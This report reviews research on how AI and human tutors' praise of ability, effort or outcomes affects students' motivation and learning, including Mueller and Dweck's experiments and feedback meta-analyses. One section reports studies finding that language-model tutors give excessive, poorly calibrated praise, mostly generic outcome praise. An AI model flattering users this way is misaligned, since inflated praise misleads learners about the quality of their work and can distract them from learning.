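# Praise from AI tutors: whether praising ability, effort or nothing in particular helps students learn

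## Kinds of praise and what they could change

An automated tutor is software that teaches through dialogue or feedback on a student's work. Older systems follow prewritten scripts. Newer ones are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text. Both often praise students. A student who solves an equation may read "Great job!" or "You're a natural at this". Most people would assume such remarks do some good, or at least no harm.

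Henderlong and Lepper (2002), in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, reviewed three decades of research and concluded that praise can strengthen a child's motivation, weaken it or leave it unchanged. The effect depends largely on what the praise implies and how the child interprets it. That research is about people praising people, and most experiments comparing types of praise still use a human experimenter and a child, so their results may not carry over to AI tutors.

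### What counts as praise

Henderlong and Lepper borrow their definition from Kanouse and colleagues (1981), who describe praise as "positive evaluations made by a person of another's products, performances, or attributes". The evaluator also presumes that the standards behind the judgement are valid. For example, a teacher who calls a proof elegant assumes she can recognise an elegant proof. The words "by a person" exclude software. In *Sycophantic Praise*, a study of flattery by language models, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) drop that condition and count as praise any positive evaluative statement about a user's attributes, performances or products.

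Several things that sound like praise fall outside the definition. "You can do it!" is encouragement, which is about future performance and often follows a poor result. "I understand why you feel that way" acknowledges a feeling without evaluating anything. Henderlong and Lepper treat "That's right" and "You scored 90%" as feedback that only informs. Vennemeyer and colleagues, however, score "That's correct" as the faintest kind of praise, so any count of how often a tutor praises depends on which definition is used.

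In *The Future of Feedback*, the report of a workshop of 50 scholars, Meyer, Köller and colleagues (2026) use the term "elaborated feedback" for explanations, hints and worked examples, rather than just marking an answer right or wrong. Elaborated feedback and praise can each occur without the other.

### One equation, seven replies

Suppose a student has to solve 3x + 5 = 20. She subtracts 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, divides by 3, and writes x = 5. A tutor could reply in any of these ways.

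| Kind of reply | Example | What it implies about why the answer came out right |
|---|---|---|
| Person praise (here ability praise) | "You're so good at algebra." | The student has a lasting talent |
| Effort praise | "You worked hard on that." | The student tried hard, and could do so again |
| Strategy praise | "Subtracting the 5 first was a smart move." | The student picked a method that she can reuse |
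| Outcome praise | "That's an excellent solution." | Nothing definite; the result is good |
| Generic praise | "Great job!" | Nothing; the student has to supply a reason herself |
| Inflated praise | "That's an incredibly brilliant solution!" | Nothing definite, but it suggests a very high standard |
| Plain information | "x = 5 is correct, since 3 × 5 + 5 = 20." | Nothing about the student; she can check the answer |

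Process praise is praise for how the student did the work, and it includes effort praise and strategy praise. Researchers often pool the two, but there are reasons to keep them separate. Corpus and Good note in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited* that effort praise can sound like a consolation prize, particularly to adolescents, and they favour praise for strategy. But strategy praise also carries information. The student who reads the strategy reply in the table learns which step to use next time. If she then does better than a classmate who read "Great job!", the reason may be the information rather than the praise. A fair test would compare the strategy reply with the same content without the compliment: "You subtracted the 5 first, which left 3x on its own."

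Inflation concerns the strength of praise, so it can attach to any of the other kinds. *Parental praise and children's exploration*, an experiment in which parents told their children either "You did well!" or "You did incredibly well!", goes by the wording: praise is inflated if it contains an adverb like "incredibly" or an adjective like "amazing". Vennemeyer and colleagues go by the situation instead. They estimate how much praise a contribution warrants, given its quality and the ability one would expect of the person, and count only the surplus:

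excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

By this measure "Great job!" may suit a twelve-year-old in her first week of algebra and be too much for an engineer.

Papers use these labels differently. *Using Large Language Models to Provide Explanatory Feedback to Human Tutors (2023)* and *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios (2025)* both classify "Great job!" or "Good job!" as outcome praise. Corpus and Good use "generic" as linguists do, for a sentence that describes what someone is like in general, such as "You are good at math", which is person praise in the table above. In *High fives motivate*, Morris and Zentall (2014) classed "You did a good job drawing" as effort praise and a bare "Yea" as ambiguous, though many readers would put both in the generic row. Comparing the words students heard is safer than comparing the names researchers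 gave them.

### Causes, goals and mindsets

A remark about one equation could affect what a student does with the next. The usual explanation starts with attribution, the cause a person assigns to a success or failure. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, sorted causes by whether they lie inside the person, whether they last and whether anyone can control them. In his original scheme, ability is internal and lasting, effort is internal and changeable, task difficulty is external and lasting, and luck is external and changeable.

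The sorting matters because different properties of a cause have different effects. Weiner (2018) argues that people feel proud of a success only when they attribute it to something in themselves, such as ability or effort. Their expectations for next time depend on whether they think the cause will last. A student who believes she solved 3x + 5 = 20 because she is good at algebra can feel proud and expect to succeed again. But if she then gets stuck on an equation with x on both sides, she may conclude that she lacks ability. A student who attributes her success to subtracting 5 from both sides can look for another step to try.

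That prediction depends on how the student understands the words. Weiner conceded in 1985 that ability can seem changeable to someone who thinks it can be learned, and that effort can seem like a fixed trait, as when people call each other lazy or industrious. Telling a student "You're such a hard worker" is person praise, even though it mentions work.

Praise could also change students' goals. *A Social-Cognitive Approach to Motivation and Personality* (Dweck and Leggett, 1988) distinguishes a performance goal, where a student wants others to judge her competent, from a learning goal, where she wants to become more competent. Offered a choice of exercises, a student with a performance goal has good reason to pick another one like 3x + 5 = 20, while a student with a learning goal has less reason to avoid one she may well get wrong.

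Dweck and Leggett trace these goals to beliefs about intelligence. People with a fixed mindset think they have a set amount of intelligence and tend to want to prove it, while those with a growth mindset think intelligence can develop and tend to want to develop theirs. The two mindsets are the ends of a continuum, as *A Growth Mindset Scale for Young Children (GM-C)* points out, and most questionnaires place people somewhere along it.

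According to the theory, ability praise leads students to see intelligence as a fixed trait that their work puts on display. This encourages performance goals, which give students a reason to avoid difficulty. Mueller and Dweck's 1998 experiments with schoolchildren are the best-known test of the theory. Each step in the theory could fail on its own. For example, a child may enjoy hearing "You're so smart" without changing her beliefs about intelligence.

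### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Praise might change how a student feels, whether she persists, how she scores during practice, or what she can do later without help. People who say that praise works can mean any of these, and improving one does not reliably improve the others.

Even in the older research on people, praise sometimes raised reported interest in a task without raising persistence. Henderlong and Lepper cite a 1999 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, by Deci and colleagues. Praise raised the interest that both children and college students reported, but it raised free-choice behaviour, meaning whether people return to a task when nobody requires it, only among the college students.

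Researchers measure persistence in different ways. Some count the minutes a person chooses to spend on a task or the problems they choose to try. Morris and Zentall asked five- and six-year-olds to imagine they had drawn pictures with mistakes in them, then asked whether they would draw again or do something else. The children never drew anything, so the study measured their intentions in a pretend situation.

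Timing also matters, because persistence shows only once something has gone wrong, and an experiment that ends before then can miss differences between students. Dweck and Leggett describe an example from a classroom study by Licht and Dweck (1984), although it did not involve praise. Children learned some psychology from a booklet, after the researchers had identified which of them tended to respond helplessly to failure and which tended to keep working at the problem. With a clear booklet, 76.6% of the helpless group mastered the material, against 68.4% of the others. When the booklet contained a confusing passage, irrelevant to the lesson, the figures were 34.6% and 71.9%.

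The gap between how students do in practice and what they can do later is the one most likely to mislead people judging an automated tutor. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) uses "learning" only for long-term retention (remembering the material) or transfer (applying it to new problems). Scores during training count as performance, and they can rise even when students aren't learning.

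Trials of AI help, rather than AI praise, show how much students' results in practice with AI can differ from their later results without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI (2026)* summarises a trial in which 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17 practised with or without an AI code generator. The AI group did far better during training, but on a test without AI straight afterwards it averaged 61.3%, compared with 62.9% for the other group. In a high-school mathematics trial that Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes, students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% better than a control group in practice but 17% worse on the exam, which they took without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning (2026)* cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI assistance improved mathematics and reading performance,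 but people then gave up sooner on tasks they had to do alone.

The doubt is about what praise adds, not whether AI tutors can teach. *StudentBench (2026)* compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. It defined learning as the score after tutoring minus the score before, and kept the final test hidden from the AI tutors.

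### Reading an effect size

Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers usually convert a difference between groups into an effect size, written d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose students who received strategy praise average 74 on a later algebra test, students who received none average 70, and the standard deviation is 10. Dividing the 4-point difference by 10 gives d = 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the praise group scores higher than about 66% of the other group, where 50% would mean no difference.

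In a class where scores are similar, with a standard deviation of 5, the same four points give d = 0.8, although no student has learned any more. Small groups also make estimates of d less precise. With 20 students in each group, a measured d of 0.4 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.2 to 1.0.

*Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries* cites two reviews of programmes that teach students a growth mindset. One put their average effect on achievement at d = 0.14, with the effect of a new programme likely to fall between −0.08 and 0.35. The other put the average at 0.05, which was not statistically significant after a correction for unpublished results. Whole tutoring systems can have larger effects. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which classes used Google's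 Gemini in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks and gained 0.26 standard deviations on a test taken without AI. Praise is a small part of what such a tutor does, so an experiment that changed only the praise and reported a larger gain in learning would need careful checking.

### Where automated praise comes from

A scripted tutor gives praise by a fixed rule, such as displaying "Great job!" or a phrase from a short list when a student enters the right answer. According to *Gaming science*, an article on games that teach scientific thinking, designers can build in whichever type and frequency of praise they think best. This makes scripted praise easy to study, since an experimenter can change the phrase without changing the rest of the lesson. However, a student who guesses correctly may get the same praise as one who struggled with the problem for twenty minutes.

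A language model composes each reply from the conversation so far, and adding a sentence of praise takes almost no extra computation. Developers can steer the model with instructions, but they cannot read every compliment in advance. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) found general praise in all 35 pieces of feedback they analysed, although the instructions given to the 2024 models had not asked for it. Meyer and colleagues see an opportunity, because a model could direct praise at effort, strategy or improvement more consistently than teachers do, but they add that students may find praise from a machine less authentic.

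Without special instructions, however, outcome praise dominated in all four language models that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested on invented users. The amount of praise also poorly matched what the situation warranted. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the warranted praise rose nearly 200-fold from the least to the most deserving tenth of cases, while the praise it gave varied only about fourfold. Excessive praise was much rarer in mathematics, where human judges found it in 2.8% of GPT-5.4's replies to school problems, compared with 49.6% of its replies on moral reasoning.

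Person praise, the kind that worries psychologists most, seems uncommon among human tutors as well. *Using Large Language Models to Provide Explanatory Feedback to Human Tutors* found one instance in 129 tutor responses. Generic praise is much more common. Morris and Zentall cite a study in which it made up 66% of parents' praise to toddlers, and in 2014 they could find no earlier experiment on its effect on motivation. The contrast between praising ability and praising effort may therefore be less relevant to what students usually hear than its fame suggests.

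A chatbot often lacks the information it needs to justify praising effort. If it receives only "x = 5", it has grounds to praise only the outcome. To praise strategy, it needs to see the student's working, and to praise effort, it needs some record of time or attempts. Henderlong and Lepper suggest that children may discount praise for hard work when they see no way the praiser could know how hard they worked. An older scripted tutor that logs every attempt could truthfully tell a student that she kept going after three wrong answers.

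## The case for praising effort and not ability

*Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) reports six experiments suggesting that praising children for being clever can reduce their motivation and make them perform worse. Most parents believe such praise helps. In a poll cited in the paper, 85% of parents thought they needed to praise a child's ability after a good performance to make the child feel smart.

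People who favour effort praise accept that ability praise feels good, but they object that it leaves a child badly prepared for the first problem she cannot solve, whereas praise for effort or strategy does not. They also think most adults already accept the argument as it applies to criticism. Parenting advice has long been to criticise what a child did and not the child, and Mueller and Dweck ask for the same separation in praise.

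The experiments behind this view all used human praisers, who spoke to the children directly or through a doll. None involved an automated tutor.

### How ability praise could backfire

When a teacher tells a girl, "You got a high score, you must be smart," the girl learns that her teacher thinks well of her. She also learns that people can judge intelligence from a test score, and Mueller and Dweck think this second lesson is the harmful one. If she accepts it and later gets a low score, she has to conclude by the same rule that she is not so smart after all.

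If she also believes that intelligence is fixed, she can do little about that conclusion. Trying harder may not appeal to her either. Dweck (2017) points out that even high effort is risky for a child with a fixed mindset, because it could lead to the judgement that she lacks ability. She can still avoid producing more evidence by picking exercises she already knows how to do, or by keeping quiet about a bad mark. Both protect her image, but she misses practice and help with the material she finds hardest.

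A girl who hears "You must have worked hard" learns to see her score as a sign of how hard she worked rather than how able she is. After a low score she may still blame herself for not working hard enough, but she can change that before the next test.

On this theory, crediting a child's success to ability, a lasting trait, may do no harm until the child meets an obstacle. Haimovitz and Corpus (2011) agree. Earlier comparisons of ability and effort praise had mostly looked at children who were succeeding, so they did not test the theory properly. Mueller and Dweck mention two findings that seem to contradict their own. Schunk found that ability praise sometimes raised children's confidence in their competence more than effort praise did. Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975) found that children improved more when told they had "excellent ability" in mathematics than when told they had worked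 hard. If the theory is right, these findings show only what happens before children run into difficulty.

### One sentence of praise, then a planned failure

Mueller and Dweck's Study 1 involved 128 fifth graders, aged 10 to 12, from schools in the American Midwest and Northeast. Each child sat with an experimenter in an empty classroom and worked on three sets of ten matrix puzzles, with four minutes for each set. In a matrix puzzle, the solver finds the piece that completes a pattern.

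The first set was moderately difficult. On average the children solved 5.2 of the ten, but the experimenter told every child that at least 80% of their answers were right. She said, "Wow, you did very well on these problems", gave a number, and added, "That's a really high score." What she said next depended on the child's group:

- 41 children heard "You must be smart at these problems."
- 41 children heard "You must have worked hard at these problems."
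- 46 children, the control group, heard nothing more.

The children then chose what kind of problems they wanted to do later, if there was time. Three of the four options expressed a performance goal, such as "problems that are pretty easy, so I'll do well". The fourth, problems "that I'll learn a lot from, even if I won't look so smart", expressed a learning goal.

The second set was meant to make the children fail. It was suitable for children two years older, and the fifth graders solved only 1.6 of the ten problems on average. The experimenter told each child that they had done "a lot worse" and had got no more than half of the answers right. The children rated how much they had enjoyed the problems and how much they would like to take them home. They also explained their poor result by dividing a disk of 36 segments among possible causes. They then did a third set, as hard as the first.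 Before the children left, the experimenter explained that the second set was for older students and that solving even one of those problems was an achievement.

| Measure | Ability praise | Effort praise | Control ("a really high score") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a performance goal | 67% | 8% | about 50% |
| Blamed low ability (segments out of 36) | 16.5 | 9.8 | 13.9 |
| Blamed low effort (segments out of 36) | 4.9 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
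| Wanted to take the problems home (1 to 6) | 3.25 | 4.53 | 4.30 |
| Enjoyed the problems (1 to 6) | 4.11 | 4.89 | 4.52 |
| Change in problems solved, first set to third | −0.92 | +1.21 | +0.13 |

The 8% is the more surprising of the two goal figures, because three of the four options were performance goals and a child choosing at random would have picked one 75% of the time. Almost all the children praised for effort chose the one option that promised learning even if it made them look less smart.

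The change in scores is the result that made the study famous. The gap between the effort and ability groups was 2.13 problems, and the pooled standard deviation of the two groups' changes was 1.58:

d = (1.21 − (−0.92)) ÷ 1.58 ≈ 1.35

If the changes follow a bell curve, the average child in the effort group did better than about 91% of the ability group. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of scores on the first set, which was 1.8, changes the effect size slightly, to about 1.2. Either estimate of the effect of this one sentence of praise is many times the average effect of whole programmes that teach a growth mindset.

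The setting must explain part of the result. The children heard the sentence from an adult who was giving them her full attention, failed badly a few minutes later and took the final test in the same session. The third set measured performance on familiar puzzles, not learning, since nobody taught the children anything between the sets. The result is good evidence that a remark can change how well a child works just after a failure, but it cannot show that children who hear such remarks all year learn less mathematics.

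### What the control group heard

The control children in the experiment received praise too, though summaries often leave this out. The experimenter told them that they had done very well and had a really high score, which Mueller and Dweck compare to saying "Good job". In this report's terms, this is outcome praise, and like generic praise it gives no reason for the success. The study had no group that worked in silence or heard only which answers were right, so it cannot show that ability praise is worse than no praise, or that effort praise is better than none.

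The control group in Study 1 received the kind of praise automated tutors give most, a general remark like "Great job!" Its change in score fell almost exactly midway between those of the other two groups, 1.05 problems above the ability group and 1.08 below the effort group. On that evidence, a tutor that replaced "Great job!" with effort praise would get about half of the difference between the effort and ability groups.

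Mueller and Dweck measured performance after failure in four of their six studies. Children praised for effort clearly outperformed the control group, which heard a neutral compliment, in two of them, and the control group clearly outperformed children praised for ability in only one. In all four studies, children praised for ability rated the problems as less enjoyable than the control group did, while children praised for effort rated them as significantly more enjoyable in two. The evidence for avoiding ability praise is therefore stronger than the evidence for replacing neutral compliments with effort praise, at least for how children feel about the work.

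### Before anything goes wrong

Study 2 gave 51 children, 17 in each group, the same three kinds of feedback and ended after the first, successful set of problems. Much as before, 69% of the ability group chose a performance goal, compared with 12% of the effort group. But enjoyment was practically identical across the groups, at 4.97 after ability praise, 5.00 after effort praise and 4.82 in the control group. The groups also did not differ significantly in their wish to take the problems home or their expectations for the next set.

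This is what the theory predicts, although groups of 17 are too small to reveal anything but a large difference. The result also means that a teacher who tells her pupils they are smart, or a company that surveys students after an easy lesson, will see cheerful children who want to continue and won't notice the problem until the work becomes difficult.

### Ruling out other explanations

Study 5, with 46 children, tested whether the results of Study 1 could have arisen because children told "You must be smart" were embarrassed to disappoint the woman who had said it. One experimenter gave the praise and then stayed out of sight. A second experimenter, who did not know what the child had heard or how the first set had gone, ran the difficult set. The ability group still blamed its failure on low ability, and its average score still fell by half a problem, while the effort group's rose by one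 (d ≈ 0.74). For scores, the planned comparison between ability and effort praise was significant, but the test across all three groups was not.

Another possibility is that the children took the puzzles for an intelligence test. In Study 6, 48 children were praised for their work on matrices but then failed on a different task, mentally assembling shapes from fragments. On the final set of these new problems, the effort group solved 6.81 on average, the control group 4.94 and the ability group 4.38. The groups did not differ this time in their wish to persist. Still, praise for one kind of puzzle apparently affected the children's work on another, which is hard to explain if they thought only the matrices measured intelligence.

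Study 3 examined what 88 children did to protect their image after the failure. They could open one of two folders, one with new strategies for the puzzles and one with other children's average scores. In the ability group 86% chose the scores, compared with 62% of the control group and 23% of the effort group. The children also wrote an anonymous description of the puzzles for a child in another state, including how many they had solved. In the ability group 38% overstated their score, compared with 13% of the effort group and 14% of the control group, and no child understated it.

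Those percentages correspond to about eleven children out of 29, four out of 30 and four out of 29, so a few more or fewer honest children would have changed the result considerably. The finding still matters to the theory because these children had nothing to gain from impressing a stranger they would never meet, which suggests that they had started to judge themselves by their scores.

The 51 children in Study 4 rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how much they agreed that people have a set amount of intelligence and can't do much to change it. Agreement averaged 4.24 after ability praise and 2.19 after effort praise. In Study 6 a similar gap remained even after the children had failed and no longer had a flattering reason to think of intelligence as permanent. However, the effect of praise on the children's choice of goals was significant in Studies 1, 2 and 3 but not in Study 4, so the link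 from praise to goals is less consistent than popular accounts suggest.

Dweck has described these results more boldly for teachers. In *The Perils and Promises of Praise* (2007), an article for the educators' association ASCD, she writes that intelligence praise brings "a short burst of pride, followed by a long string of negative consequences". The 1998 experiments do show several negative consequences, but they followed the children for only a single session. The original paper includes the caveats that the tasks were new to the children, who did them one at a time with an adult, and that children may respond differently elsewhere.

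### Younger children and smaller changes of wording

Kamins and Dweck (1999), in *Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism*, tested whether the effect extends beyond intelligence. They had 64 kindergartners, about five and a half years old, act out stories with dolls. In four of the stories, the child's doll did a job well, such as finishing a puzzle, and a teacher doll praised it. Some children heard person praise ("I'm very proud of you", "You're a good girl" or "You're really good at this"). Others heard outcome praise ("That's the right way to do it"). The rest heard process praise ("You must have tried really hard" or "You found a good way to do it"), followed by a question about other ways that might work.

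After three successes, the two groups gave similar ratings to their work and themselves. The next two stories involved mistakes, and in the last one the child built a Lego house and the teacher noticed that it had no windows. Children who had heard person praise rated the house 1.97 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.48 for those who had heard process praise. They were also less likely to say that the story made them feel smart, good or nice, which Kamins and Dweck take as a sign of contingent self-worth, the feeling that one's worth depends on doing well. Asked what happened next, children in the person group said things like "I'd be punished", while one in the process group said, "I'd take it apart and put in the windows."

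The study has weak points. Before the mistakes, all the groups' ratings were close to the top of the scale, so a difference could hardly have shown. The children also acted out a failure rather than experiencing a real one. And the strategy version of process praise invited children to think of alternatives, which is a useful prompt in itself, although Kamins and Dweck found no significant difference between this version and the plain effort version.

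The outcome group, who were told "That's the right way to do it", rated the house at 3.25 and themselves nearly as highly as the process group did. Their feedback barely counts as praise, but it avoided most of the harm on these two measures. However, these children were about as likely as the person group to believe that poor schoolwork is a sign of badness and that badness lasts.

Cimpian, Arce, Markman and Dweck (2007) tested a much smaller difference in wording, telling some children "You're a good drawer" and others "You did a good job drawing". According to the British Psychological Society's digest of the study, children who had heard the first sentence lost interest when someone later criticised a drawing, and failed to think of ways to correct it. Those who had heard the second responded better and thought of ways to fix the drawing. The researchers call the first sentence "generic"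 in the linguistic sense, so it counts as person praise in this report, while "Great job!" is much closer to the second.

Neither sentence mentions effort. Morris and Zentall count the second as effort praise, but taken literally it only evaluates the result. The experiment therefore supports this view's warning against praise that names a trait, but it gives little evidence on whether a tutor should praise hard work.

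In everyday life, children hear both praise for ability (person praise) and praise for effort (process praise). Zentall and Morris (2010), in *Good job, you're so smart*, gave 135 kindergartners different mixtures of the two. According to the summary in *Effects of Praise and "Easy" Feedback on Children's Persistence and Self-Evaluations*, by Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues, children persisted more when process praise made up a larger share of what they heard. For tutor designers, this implies that an occasional "You're so smart" need not undo the benefit of process praise. However, Bennett-Pierre and colleagues' own experiment found no difference between person and process praise, and later attempts to repeat the original findings have had mixed results.

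### Praise at home

Laboratory sessions last minutes, so supporters of this view also rely on studies of families. Gunderson and colleagues recorded how parents praised their toddlers. In their 2013 study, children who had heard more process praise tended to have a stronger growth mindset about five years later. The follow-up, *Parent praise to toddlers predicts fourth grade academic achievement* (Gunderson et al., 2018), linked that praise to achievement in mathematics and reading comprehension in fourth grade, seven years after the recordings.

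Both studies are correlational. The parents were not assigned a style of praise, and those who remark on how a toddler solved a puzzle may also read to her more or give her harder puzzles. *Peer Feedback Reflects the Mindset and Academic Motivation of Learners* also notes that Gunderson and colleagues found no direct relation between process praise and achievement. The link was indirect, because children who received more process praise tended to have a growth mindset, and children with a growth mindset tended to do better.

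These beliefs were about whether traits such as intelligence can change. The children's preference for challenging over easy tasks did not mediate the effect. This fits poorly with the mechanism, in which choosing safe tasks is a main way that ability praise leads to poor results. Together with the lack of a goal difference in Study 4, it suggests that the theory's claims about beliefs are better supported than its claims about goals.

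### What a tutor built on this view would say

An automated tutor that followed this advice would never tell a student that she is a natural at algebra or "such a hard worker". Mueller and Dweck suspected that describing effort as a trait could undermine the benefits of praising it, though they did not test this.

A tutor that praises effort would base its praise on how the student got her answer. Dweck's article for ASCD includes model sentences for teachers, and most of them are long because they describe what the student did. One praises a student for trying "all kinds of strategies on that math problem" until one worked. Suppose a student gets 3x + 5 = 20 wrong twice by dividing only part of the equation by 3, and then solves it. A tutor might write, "You changed your approach after two tries and subtracted the 5 first. That made the division work." Education Week's *Teenagers are skeptical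 of praise for good* (2018) quotes Amemiya, who studies how adolescents interpret praise, as saying that mentioning the strategy gives students information about what they did correctly and what they can keep improving. Amemiya adds that parents and teachers seem to have heard only the part of the advice about praising effort.

A student who solves the equation in ten seconds should get no admiration for it. Dweck would tell the student "that was too easy for you" and offer something more challenging, and a tutor could do the same by moving on to 5x + 3 = 2x + 18. Dweck had already warned teachers in *Caution–Praise Can Be Dangerous* (1999) that well-meant praise can make students suspect their teacher thinks they aren't capable of more.

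The hardest case is the student who has worked for twenty minutes and is still wrong. Dweck suggests saying "I liked the effort you put in" and then immediately offering to work out together what the student doesn't understand. The offer is essential because a student who has already tried hard learns nothing from being told to try harder. Mueller and Dweck left open whether effort praise could make students more disappointed when hard work fails. Their experiments could not answer that because the children heard the praise only once, after what they believed was a success.

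## The case that information teaches and praise does not

Dweck wants teachers to praise a struggling student's effort and then offer help. Some feedback researchers agree with offering help but doubt that the praise adds much. They think the choice between praising ability and effort matters less than whether the reply contains something the student can use on her next attempt.

The evidence for this view comes from reviews that pool hundreds of studies of feedback. These reviews cover far more people than the experiments on ability and effort praise, but most of their studies did not involve praise. The largest reviews also draw mainly on feedback from people and older computer programs, not chatbots.

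### How praise could distract a student

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, tried to explain why feedback sometimes makes people perform worse. In their feedback intervention theory, people compare their performance with a goal and act when they notice a gap. They can attend to only a few gaps at once, and only those gaps affect what they do. Feedback influences their behavior by changing what they attend to.

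According to the theory, attention can go to the details of a task, to the task as a whole or to the self. Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 adds 5 to both sides instead of subtracting it and gets x = 25/3. If the tutor asks "What undoes adding 5?", her attention goes to a detail. If the tutor says "You've solved four out of six so far", it goes to the task as a whole. If the tutor says "You're usually so good at this", it goes to herself, and she may start wondering whether she really is good at it, or what the tutor thinks of her now.

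In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), a shorter account published two years later, Kluger and DeNisi give two reasons why attention to the self hurts performance. It uses up mental capacity that the task needs, and it produces feelings that can get in the way. They therefore expected both praise and destructive criticism to make feedback less effective, since both make people think about themselves. In their data, feedback containing either one improved performance less than feedback without it.

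In Mueller and Dweck's theory, praising ability harms students only after they fail. In Kluger and DeNisi's, a compliment can distract a student even while she is doing well, because it draws her attention to herself, and praise for effort might do the same. But they expect attention to the self to do less harm on easy tasks, where it may even improve performance, much as people often do simple things faster when someone is watching. "You're so quick!" could therefore be harmless in a times-tables drill but unhelpful in a student's first week of algebra.

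### How often feedback makes things worse

Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations, comparing people who received feedback with people who did not. Feedback improved performance on average (d = 0.41) but lowered it in more than a third of cases. Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was good or bad news could explain this.

Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, reproduce part of the breakdown. Feedback that included praise had an average effect of 0.09, based on 80 effects, and feedback without praise averaged 0.34, based on 358. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received feedback with praise did better than about 54% of those who received no feedback, and the average person who received feedback without praise did better than about 63%. Hattie and Timperley write that "no praise" has a greater impact,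 but the people in that group still received feedback, so the comparison doesn't show that silence is better than a compliment.

Feedback from a computer had an average effect of 0.41, compared with 0.23 for other feedback. That would fit the theory if people worry less about how they look when feedback comes from a computer. But these studies are at least thirty years old, and a compliment from a chatbot that has followed a student's work for an hour may feel more personal than a message from a 1980s program.

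Students like praise, but that doesn't show that it helps them learn. Hattie and Timperley cite a survey in which only 10% of adolescents wanted their teachers to say nothing when they did well. Kluger and DeNisi criticise an influential 1956 review by Ammons for treating people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their performance.

### Four levels of feedback

Hattie and Timperley argue that good feedback helps a student answer three questions: what she is aiming for, how she is getting on, and what she should do next. They sort feedback into four levels, shown here with examples for the student who wrote x = 25/3.

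| Level | What the feedback is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the work is right, or what it lacks | "x = 25/3 is not correct." |
| Process | How to do this kind of work | "To undo an addition, subtract the same number from both sides." |
| Self-regulation | How the student can check and direct her own work | "Put your answer back into the equation and see if you get 20." |
| Self | The student as a person | "You're a great student." |

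Self-level feedback comes last because it rarely answers any of the three questions. "You're a great student" gives her no clue that she should have subtracted, and may distract her from the equation. Hattie and Timperley consider process and self-regulation feedback the most powerful for deep understanding. Task feedback can also help a great deal, but often only with the question it addresses. They cite work by Thompson (1998) in which students improved on the questions they had received feedback about but didn't apply it to others. A student who learns to check an answer by substituting it into the equation can do the same with any other equation.

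They also count "Great effort" as self-level feedback, alongside "Good girl". On its own, it has the same fault by their standard as "You're so smart", because it doesn't mention anything the student did. They make an exception for praise linked to the work, such as telling a student she did well by applying a particular concept. They call its effects "much greater" but later in the same passage describe them as "more, but still limited", and they give no separate figure for it.

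### The 2020 re-analysis

Hattie and Timperley estimated the effect of feedback by averaging the results of existing meta-analyses, which gave an average effect size of 0.79. This method can count a study more than once if it appears in several meta-analyses. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) instead combined 994 effects from 435 individual studies with about 61,000 participants. The average was 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative. Removing 35 extreme values reduced the average to 0.48. The most extreme values, which were above 10, came from a review of music as a reward.

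They then compared three types of feedback.

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective: right or wrong, usually with the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information: corrective, plus help with managing one's own learning | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

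Feedback that contained more information had larger effects on average, as this view predicts, but the results varied widely. About 83% of the variation across all the studies reflected real differences between them rather than chance, as did 74% of the variation among the high-information studies. The high-information average of 0.99 standard deviations is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much a particular hint from a particular tutor will raise scores.

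The averages are also probably too high. Effects published in journals averaged 0.49, compared with 0.36 in dissertations, which suggests that disappointing results often went unpublished. Studies that only compared students before and after feedback averaged 0.63, while those with a control group averaged 0.42. The classification by type is rough, because the researchers relied on the studies' abstracts, and the three types cover only 319 effects, a third of those left after removing extreme values. The studies are also old, with a median publication year of 1985.

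The table has no row for praise. The closest row, reinforcement or punishment, mixes pleasant and unpleasant consequences, so its figure of 0.24 is weak evidence about praise such as "Great job!". The findings on motivation have the same problem. Feedback had a smaller average effect on motivation (0.33) than on cognitive outcomes such as test scores (0.51), and 21% of the effects on motivation were negative. Rewards or punishments made up 86% of the interventions that produced those negative effects. This is a reason to be cautious about gold stars, but supporters of self-determination theory, which explains motivation by needs such as competence and autonomy, would not equate a gold star with sincere encouragement.

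### Where elaborated feedback stands now

Researchers still mostly agree that explanations help. According to Meyer and colleagues, meta-analyses show that elaborated feedback works better than only telling students whether they are right or what the correct answer is. Some participants in their workshop warned against overstating this, because the underlying studies may be too small or the meta-analyses biased. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) combined 116 digital feedback interventions and found an average effect of 0.41. Even telling students only whether they were right was better than giving no feedback.

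Meyer and colleagues describe the evidence on praise as mixed. Praise can strengthen motivation when it recognises effort, strategy or progress, but it can reduce engagement when it implies that the student has already reached the goal. Kluger and DeNisi's theory suggests why engagement might fall. If people work to close the gap between a result and a goal, a student who reads "Great job!" on her first draft may conclude that there is no gap left.

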